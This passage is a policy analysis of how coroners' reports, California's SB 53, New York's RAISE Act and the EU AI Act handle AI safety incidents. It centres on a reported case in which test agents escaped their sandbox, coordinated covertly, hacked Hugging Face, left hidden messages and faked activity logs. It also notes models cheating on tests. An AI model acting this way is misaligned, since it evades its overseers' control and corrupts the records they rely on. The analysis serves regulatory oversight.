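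The Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for the law on coroners, appears in seven of the 25 entries on the first list. The health department and the question-and-answer website Quora have also appeared. Publicity probably works best on organisations that worry about their reputation, and a small, little-known company may not care.

Organisations may reply promptly but promise very little. Baker and colleagues (2023) read 210 replies to 214 reports on deaths associated with mental health between 2010 and 2020, according to the review *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*. They found that organisations gave generic answers, cited existing policies that would not have prevented the death, or blamed others. An organisation that responds in any of these ways will not appear on the Chief Coroner's list, because it has still replied.

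Nobody is responsible for checking whether recipients keep their promises. The two US safety boards can track what happens after a recommendation is accepted, but a coroner learns of a broken promise only if another person dies and the second investigation uncovers it.

### Repeated warnings and missing analysis

Coroners often raise the same concerns. The opioid researchers found repeated failures to monitor patients and keep accurate records. DAC Beachcroft's *Future Death Reports 2026* (2026), a law firm's review of more than 300 health and social care reports from 2025, observes that the problems are rarely unique to the organisation involved. If twenty coroners write to twenty hospitals about the same fault, each hospital may fix its own procedures while the national rule that caused the fault stays in place.

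Somebody would have to read the reports together to notice this. The Ministry of Justice used to publish summaries of them but no longer does. In *Update on categorisation of Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports*, the Chief Coroner, Durran, announced that she would stop sorting reports into categories, because coroners' role is to issue them and not to analyse policy. She left government departments and other bodies to learn from the reports. Much of the analysis now comes from academics and law firms, who have no authority to demand a national response. Hill Dickinson warns that as the number of reports grows, executives and regulators may give each one less attention.

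A central team could correct this serious weakness without changing the coroners' powers. The coroners' independence and the low threshold for writing a report would be much harder to recreate. A department that wanted to suppress a warning would have to persuade the coroner, who is a judge, not to write it, and then the Chief Coroner not to publish it.

### AI and the limits of a system that begins with a death

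No published coroner's report appears to be about a chatbot or another general-purpose AI system, although one could be easy to miss without central analysis of the reports. The closest example is the report on Molly Russell's death, which concerned algorithms that choose what users see.

A coroner who investigated a death involving a chatbot could write to the developer, Ofcom and the technology secretary at the same time, without first establishing whose responsibility it was. That would be useful for a product at the edge of several regulators' remits. The technology secretary would have to answer within 56 days, and the public would normally see the answer.

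But the coroner would need the conversations between the user and the chatbot, and the cases of Meta and Google suggest that a technology company may be slow to hand them over. A near miss would not lead to an inquest, so no coroner would have a duty to report it. This would be the case if an AI agent escaped its developer's control and somebody stopped it before it hurt anyone.

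## State AI laws in California and New York, and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No one was killed or injured. California law already required AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but state officials said this one did not meet the law's threshold. If they read the law correctly, someone needed to tell the legislature that the threshold was too high.

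### How the breach became known

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computer systems, and had confined the models to an environment with no direct internet access. The models got out and took answers to the test from Hugging Face's production database.

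The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents cause an outage | OpenAI's security staff, who do not yet see the wider problem |
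| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, which it has also reported to law enforcement | The public, but not whose agents did it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI, which tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports | The public, in much more detail |

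Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. The company has since accepted that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. The leaders who handled the July outage had not understood what the agents' messages to each other meant, although colleagues had seen some of that activity in May.

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack by itself. The agents had reached a limited set of its internal datasets and several credentials. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The public learned of the breach first from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that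 companies in the United States have no general duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it causes concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident only if they decide that it matters to investors, and they then have four business days to do so.

In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

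The two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the six days before OpenAI's own alert. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that around 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

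### What developers must report in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any *frontier developer*, meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning.

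Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to do so. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover it.

The definition of a critical safety incident has four branches.

| Branch | Event | Harm required |
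|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from that risk |
| Loss of control | A frontier model escapes control | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

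A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

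The deception provision does not apply when a model deceives its developer during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

Developers report incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. They must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and the report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center portal, but OES is only required to review reports from developers.

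Large developers must also send OES a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This duty is relevant to models still in testing.

### Why officials said the breach did not qualify

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That fairly describes the law's purpose but does not explain how OES applied the definition.

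Three of the branches are easy to rule out. Even if the agents had accessed model weights, nobody died or was injured as a result. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents for a time, but this caused no physical harm either. The catastrophe branch comes closer to applying, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, both of which are behaviours listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. However, the known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

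The deception branch is harder to rule out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered its three elements soon after the breach. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but that the agents might instead have simply used every available means to finish their task. They also thought the exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether agents would deceive it and attack a real company. KQED read the exception broadly enough to cover the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the words "this behavior" favour the narrower reading.

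Arnold and Llerena were most doubtful about the third element, materially increased catastrophic risk. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage it could do, and a breach with limited financial losses is far less serious than mass injury.

Later evidence strengthened the case for reporting. The METR report described agents that left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much more like an attempt to get around monitoring. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said current models were capable enough to make loss-of-control incidents possible. A lawyer could now reasonably argue that all three elements were present. Snow testified sixteen days before these reports appeared, so he judged the incident without some of the most important evidence.

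SB 53 creates this problem by letting a developer decide for itself whether an event meets the definition, while giving OES no express power to demand the logs that would show whether the decision was right. Arnold and Llerena point out that an agency needs a report to find out whether a model deceived anyone or became more dangerous, but that under SB 53 a developer has to report only after it has established these things.

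The reporting deadline would have made little difference if it had run from 20 July, because OpenAI told the public the next day. If the law had covered near misses and the deadline had run from late May, a report would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. That could have made a great difference, but only if the people who saw the early activity had recognised its importance and told whoever was responsible for reporting. OpenAI's own procedures failed at this step.

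### What reaches the legislature

SB 53 requires three annual reports to the legislature that could lead to changes in the law. From 1 January 2027, OES must send the governor and the legislature anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Since few companies train models large enough for SB 53 to cover, OES may have to remove most of the useful detail to make the companies hard to identify.

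OES and the Attorney General may also send individual incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but they must "strongly consider" the risks first. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and the versions that legislators receive may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025).

Neither channel does much to show that the threshold is too high. The annual summary covers only critical safety incidents, which excludes any event below the threshold. If no developer reports anything, the summary may show zero incidents in a year when agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers.

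The second annual report comes from the Department of Technology, which must recommend whether and how to update three definitions that determine which companies the law covers: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Governor Newsom's office (2025) described this more broadly as advice on "appropriate updates to the law", but the statute does not instruct the department to advise on "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", the terms that determine what companies must report. The department could tell legislators that the computing threshold is out of date without addressing whether loss of control should be reportable before it causes injury.

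The third report comes from the Attorney General and contains anonymised, aggregated information about whistleblower reports from frontier developers. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that their company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They do not have to wait for a critical safety incident, so legislators could learn from this report about a danger that the threshold excludes. But an employee has to come forward first, and the Attorney General is not instructed to say whether the definition should change.

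The quarterly summaries of internal risk are even less likely to reach legislators, although a developer would probably first report agents escaping during a test in one of them. OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff who need the information. The law does not expressly allow OES to pass them on, as it does with some other reports, and the annual summary does not cover them. A developer that makes no assessment would also have no summary to submit.

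California once considered a simpler way to correct the law. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust definitions by regulation. To address opponents' concerns, legislators removed this power, along with a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

Under SB 53, an OES official can write to the legislature to say that the threshold is wrong, and the Department of Technology can go beyond its three definitions. But no official is required to do so, and neither the governor nor the legislature is required to answer. Snow's view became public because he appeared at a hearing, much as British regulators revealed gaps in their powers when MPs questioned them.

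News coverage and political pressure have instead prompted most of the response. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the breach. OpenAI, which had opposed a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. By December, less than a year after the law took effect, lawmakers wanted to review it, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

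Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up independent organisations to assess AI models from January 2027, according to Senator McNerney's office. These organisations might find dangers that a developer has missed or played down, but the scheme is voluntary.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the breach. That bill would also have required annual outside audits. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Legislators can update it, but the formal process for advising them does not cover the definition that excluded the breach.

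### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the breach. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) identifies DIGIT as the body that will monitor incidents and enforce the law.

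A financial regulator may be better prepared than an emergency agency to question a large company about its internal controls. But according to Arnold and Llerena, New York and California define a critical safety incident the same way, as does Illinois, which has passed a similar law. If the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold, a repeat of it in 2027 would fall below New York's too, and the 72-hour reporting deadline would not apply.

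The original New York bill covered a broader range of incidents, defined as those that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model acting without a user's request or escaping human control. A spokesman for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press in 2025 that the definition could include events that had not yet led to harm. The breach would have been much more likely to qualify under that wording.

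Using one definition spares developers from working out which states need a report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws in terms of the same tools: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But all three laws also share the definition's weakness, which each legislature will have to correct separately.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help states that have no frontier AI law and could let officials notice a pattern across several reports, but it can only spread information that developers have already given New York. California's list of permitted recipients does not expressly include other states.

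Matias and Zhang identify further gaps in the RAISE Act. Its threshold, based on training cost and computing power, does not reflect how much autonomy an agent has, which tools it can use or where people deploy it. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When people run a model on their own computers, its developer may never see what goes wrong, so Matias and Zhang want to extend reporting duties to other companies in the supply chain. They also warn that the act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

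### GovAI's seven recommendations and the Carnegie report

In September 2026 Zaheed Kara of GovAI, a research organisation, used the Hugging Face breach to propose changes to state and EU reporting rules. OpenAI had notified EU authorities of the breach, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* found that neither set of rules reliably led to independent investigation or shared lessons. Kara recommends that policymakers:

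- require developers to report near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways of attributing agents' actions;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test *safe harbour* arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

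Including near misses would have made the most difference in this case. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) had already defined an incident as an event that caused harm or could have caused it, and listed the discovery of new risks among the uses of reports. When Hugging Face announced the breach, it still could not say which model had attacked it, so better attribution would also have helped.

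An independent investigation with a legal right to evidence, like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, could have covered the period that METR and Redwood Research had to leave out. Checking on repairs, as recommended, would add the follow-up that SB 53 lacks.

None of the seven recommendations would require an agency to tell legislators when the reporting law itself has failed. An investigator who can recommend changes only to developers might help them improve their tests while the definition stays the same.

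In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a more favourable assessment of SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose information about them, and government checks their claims.

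That is a good reason to begin with a modest law, but also to set a low reporting threshold, because a law designed to produce evidence should capture events that surprise experts. The most useful evidence about the breach came from voluntary disclosures rather than SB 53's incident reports. The Carnegie report itself says that California needs to ensure developers report enough information about serious incidents, and should expand its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

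Singer and colleagues also list how to sort incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. One of them has since joined OES, so their advice may influence how the office handles reports. But even careful sorting can't reveal incidents that nobody had to report.

### The case against wider reporting

Some objections to a lower threshold are serious. A report under SB 53 needs only four pieces of information, but finding out what to report can take much more work than filing it. OpenAI had not run its monitoring of models' written reasoning on the evaluations that led to the breach. It later estimated that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A duty to report near misses would put pressure on developers to monitor every test, which would take considerable computing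 and staff time.

This expense seems reasonable for a company with more than $500 million in revenue that is testing whether its models can hack. It is harder to justify for a small developer, which is why the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing the cost by letting developers report less urgent matters periodically and, during an emergency, send a short notice first and a full account after they have contained the problem.

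A larger difficulty is the number of reports. Models often cheat on tests, and before the breach METR had found them doing so routinely on its hardest tasks. If every attempt to cheat counted as a near miss, OES could receive thousands of reports and overlook the few that mattered. Aviation officials had records of near misses before the 2025 collision near Washington but did not prevent it.

Legislators could avoid most of this with a narrow trigger, requiring a report whenever a model leaves its test environment without permission and gains access to somebody else's computer system. That would cover the Hugging Face breach and the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, but not a model that copies an answer from a file inside its own test. The trigger would miss some early warnings, including the agents' first messages to each other. Arnold and Llerena would also include unexpected events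 that reveal advanced capabilities or security failures. They would give an agency limited power to refine this broad category as officials learn which reports are useful, so that it stays workable.

Incident reports can also help attackers. An account of how an agent escaped could help somebody repeat the attack before the affected companies fix their software, and a government database of such accounts would be an attractive target. The legislature cited public safety when it exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. These risks are good reasons to delay publication and protect the database, but not to keep the information from the state. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published substantial accounts while investigations continued, and Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts with identifying many of the questions that OpenAI still had to answer.

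Mandatory reporting could make companies less candid if they expect each report to lead to a lawsuit or a fine. They might run fewer difficult tests or avoid writing down what their staff suspect. The safe harbour that GovAI recommends is meant to reduce this fear, but it would need limits. If it protected a company that had ignored warnings from its staff for weeks, it would remove much of the incentive to report early.

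## The EU AI Act: expert alerts and systems that comply but remain dangerous

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers far more than the state laws in California and New York. It bans a short list of practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as recruitment and policing, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, enforce most of the rest.

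The Act provides four ways to alert someone who can act on a danger that these rules do not control.

| Route | Who gives notice | Trigger | Who receives it | Required reply | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alert (Article 90) | Scientific panel | Reason to suspect that a model poses an EU-wide risk or belongs in the most strictly regulated class | AI Office | A decision within two weeks, without reasons | None stated |
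| Compliant but dangerous system (Article 82) | National authority | A finding that a high-risk system complies but still presents a risk | Commission and other member states | A decision on the national measure, with no fixed deadline | None stated |
| Annual review (Articles 7 and 112) | Commission | Once a year | European Parliament and Council | None | None stated |
| Incident report (Article 55) | Developer of a model with systemic risk | A serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None | None stated |

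Only the annual review goes to legislators. The other three reach officials who can act against a particular model or system but cannot change the Act.

The routes also start at different times. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the AI Office could not compel them to do anything until 2 August 2026, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that in May 2026 member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on amending the Act. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the amendment moved the start of the duties on organisations that use the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

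### The scientific panel's power to raise an alert

The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most work in academia, and none may have a job or contract with an AI developer that could affect their independence. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

Under the legal text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or if a model meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties to assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The law presumes that a model meets the conditions if its developer used more than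 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* shows that the drafters wanted alerts to identify models whose developers had failed to notify the Commission.

The panel can use the first ground without showing that anyone has broken the law, so an alert can cover a model whose developer complies with every rule. But the risk must be concrete and come from a particular model. If the experts concluded that a whole generation of models was becoming harder to monitor, they would have to tie that concern to a specific model or raise it as general advice.

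An alert must identify a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. Unlike the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, the panel does not have to propose a remedy or estimate its cost.

Getting the experts to agree may be harder than writing the alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's procedures, requires a majority of all members to approve an alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, whereas a coroner in England can issue a warning alone. The regulation's stated reason for the majority is that an alert could have consequences for a developer. That is a fair concern about a public accusation, but less so about a confidential request for officials to look into something.

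Panel members can start work on an alert without the Commission's permission, but they are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so anyone who drafts an alert unprompted is apparently unpaid. If they need evidence from a developer, at least a third of the panel must support a request, and the AI Office decides whether to pursue it. The AI Office also helps to run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The experts, though independent of AI companies, therefore rely on the office they are supposed to alert for much of their information and administrative support.

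The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on a complete alert. If it first asks for more information, the two weeks start when that information arrives. It can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model, or ask the developer to reduce the risk. In the most serious cases, the Commission can request that the developer restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Before using any of these powers, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

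If the AI Office decides to do nothing, it closes the alert. The regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help, but not when it dismisses a warning about a dangerous model. It doesn't have to tell the AI Board about the dismissal. One of the Act's explanatory recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations". But recitals are not binding, and under Article 90 the Commission "may" use its powers but doesn't have to.

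The public might never learn of an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. The regulation does not list alerts among the documents to publish, and elsewhere it mentions them separately from opinions. An alert could still arguably count as an opinion, since alerting the AI Office is one of the panel's ordinary tasks. Members have also signed confidentiality declarations that would make it risky to publicise an alert themselves. Their one way to put evidence on the record is a hearing, which the chair can have the secretariat organise if three members ask. The hearing's conclusions must be public.

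The Commission had announced no qualified alert by 25 November 2026. The panel may have sent one anyway, because the Commission has no clear duty to announce alerts, but the panel has apparently worked by less formal means so far. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and self-improving AI. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

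An alert about those incidents would have added little, because the AI Office was already looking into them. The power to issue alerts matters more when officials have overlooked a danger or would rather not confront a company. The panel is six months old and has had little chance to show whether it would issue one in those cases.

### When a system complies but is still dangerous

A system can meet every requirement and still cause harm. Suppose a program for ranking job applicants has good documentation, representative training data and a human who can overrule it. Recruiters may still accept its rankings so readily that people with career gaps due to illness never get an interview. An authority that could act only against breaches of the rules would be unable to intervene.

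Article 82 deals with this case, using a procedure that EU product safety law already applied to goods such as machinery. It has five steps:

1. A national market surveillance authority has good reason to think that an AI system presents a risk, and evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. After consulting the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, it finds that a high-risk system complies but still endangers people's health, safety or rights, or another public interest.
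3. It orders the company responsible to remove the risk, and may set a deadline. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU.
4. The member state immediately informs the Commission and the other member states. It identifies the system and its supply chain, and describes the risk and the national measures.
5. The Commission consults the member state and the company, decides whether the measure is justified, and proposes a different one if necessary. It must send its decision to both of them and inform the other member states.

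This is the closest thing in the Act to a mandatory notification. The authority must report its finding, and the Commission must reach a decision. The authority can order a remedy before the Commission decides.

Article 82 requires the Commission to begin its consultation "without undue delay" but sets no deadline for its decision. When member states disagree about a system that breaks the rules, Article 81 normally gives the Commission six months to decide. A company that has complied with the law arguably has a stronger claim to a prompt decision than one that has not.

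The larger weakness is that the Commission is only required to judge the national measure. If a system complies with the Act and is still dangerous, one of the Act's requirements may be too weak, and other companies may be selling similar systems that meet it. Article 82 does not oblige the Commission to consider whether the requirement should change, or to tell legislators that it may be too weak. National authorities could therefore correct several recruitment programs without the requirement changing.

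Article 82 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so a companion chatbot used purely for entertainment would usually fall outside it. Until the postponed requirements take effect, authorities can judge the compliance of only a few systems.

### The annual review of two lists

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses or the list of banned practices, and to send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments. The review takes place even if nobody has been hurt and no official has raised the subject.

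The Commission can change the high-risk list itself, through a *delegated act* under Article 7. It can add a use if the systems involved pose at least as much risk as those already listed, and if the use falls within one of eight existing areas, such as education, employment or law enforcement. The Parliament and the Council then normally have three months to object. This is much faster than passing a new law, and few governments elsewhere have given a regulator a similar power over AI.

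Addressing a danger outside the eight areas requires ordinary legislation, as does any new ban. The Parliament and the Council receive the findings of the annual review, but only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation. If the Commission reports that no change is needed, the Parliament and the Council cannot propose an amendment themselves. Either can formally request a proposal under the EU treaties, and the Commission must then give reasons if it refuses. The discovery of a risk does not by itself trigger this comply-or-explain duty.

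Two annual assessments should have been complete by August 2026. The Commission asked for views on both lists in a mid-2025 consultation on high-risk systems, but it is unclear what findings, if any, it sent to the Parliament and the Council in either year. The Act does not separately require it to publish the findings.

For frontier AI, what the review covers matters more than how often it happens. Both lists mainly concern what people use AI systems for. The danger that a model will escape during a test does not depend on what the model is used for, and neither list contains the wording that determines whether a developer must report such an escape. California's annual review of its own definitions has the same gap.

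By August 2028 the Commission must consider whether to add new areas to the high-risk list and whether supervision under the Act works well enough. It must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029. It may propose an amendment sooner, but the only review it must carry out before August 2028 is the annual review of the two lists.

### OpenAI's reports to the AI Office

Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). In 2026 the AI Office learned of three incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and the company did not handle them all the same way.

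| Incident | What OpenAI sent | Why the duty was in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Notified the AI Office | Limited harm, and an unreleased model was chiefly responsible |
| Takeover of a German wiki | An incident report, on an undisclosed date | No measurable harm |
| "RubyGems" security incident | No formal report when the Commission was asked in September | Unclear how serious an incident must be |

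The Act defines a serious incident by its result. As Hennis sets out, an AI system's failure must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The July breach of Hugging Face does not easily fit any of these. Hugging Face could have argued that stolen credentials and the cost of repairs were serious harm to property. A leak of personal data might have counted as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

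Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the breach was reportable. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that it was, but that future incidents may not be. (A Maarten Herbosch is also on the scientific panel.) Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the definition arguably did not cover the breach, and cite Herbosch and Bastians in support. They note that Commission guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, so they do not settle the matter.

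Even if the harm was serious enough, the duty may depend on which model caused it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Article 55 applies once a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI said an internal research model it had never released was chiefly responsible for the breach. But the agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which Arnold and Llerena distinguish from the unreleased model, and its involvement gave the AI Office a better argument that the duty applied.

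It might not have that argument next time. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If an unreleased model escaped by itself, its developer could say the whole episode was part of a test. The Commission could reply that a test stops being internal when an agent enters somebody else's computers, and that the Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, though the drafters probably had planned trials in mind rather than accidental ones. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as an open question in the Commission's investigation. The question affects some of the most dangerous incidents, because developers often test their most capable models with some safeguards switched off.

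The wiki incident was further from the legal threshold. For two months, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language site to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI publicly confirmed the episode on 5 September, and two days later a Commission spokesperson said the company had filed a report. He would not say when the Commission received it, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the "undue delay" standard.

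OpenAI had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which makes it easier to report a doubtful case. Hennis (2026) observes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that signatories recognise a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". The code also replaces the Act's vague deadline with fixed ones, such as five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But there is still no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves strangely without doing measurable damage.

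The code covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Developers must consider them when identifying systemic risks. If near misses suggest that those risks are no longer acceptable, developers must reassess their safety framework and may have to update the model report they give the AI Office. Officials could therefore learn of a near miss indirectly, some time later, if the developer thought it important enough.

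A developer that does not want to report an incident can still take advantage of the uncertainty. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report about the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. An incident at a less prominent company might have escaped the office's attention. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from civil society groups who want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about themselves, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on those claims.

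The notice about Hugging Face did lead to action. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. By late November it had asked both companies how many times their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

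The EU's main advantage over California is that its enforcement body, the AI Office, can ask questions without waiting for a valid report. The EU's definition of an incident, like California's, is too narrow. But the AI Office is asking about the companies' conduct, and it has no duty to tell the Parliament and the Council that the definition nearly excluded the incidents it is investigating.

### What the Commission has to explain

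The Commission's duty to explain its decisions is weakest for expert alerts and incident reports, where speed matters most. The EU's existing rules for the European Systemic Risk Board are a better model, because they require the Commission to either act on the Board's recommendations or justify rejecting them.

Some discretion is reasonable, because explaining every closed alert fully in public might expose an investigation in progress. The AI Office could avoid that risk by giving its reasons to the panel and the AI Board in confidence and publishing a short notice later. Amending the 2025 regulation would be enough to make this change, because the Commission wrote the procedure in it.

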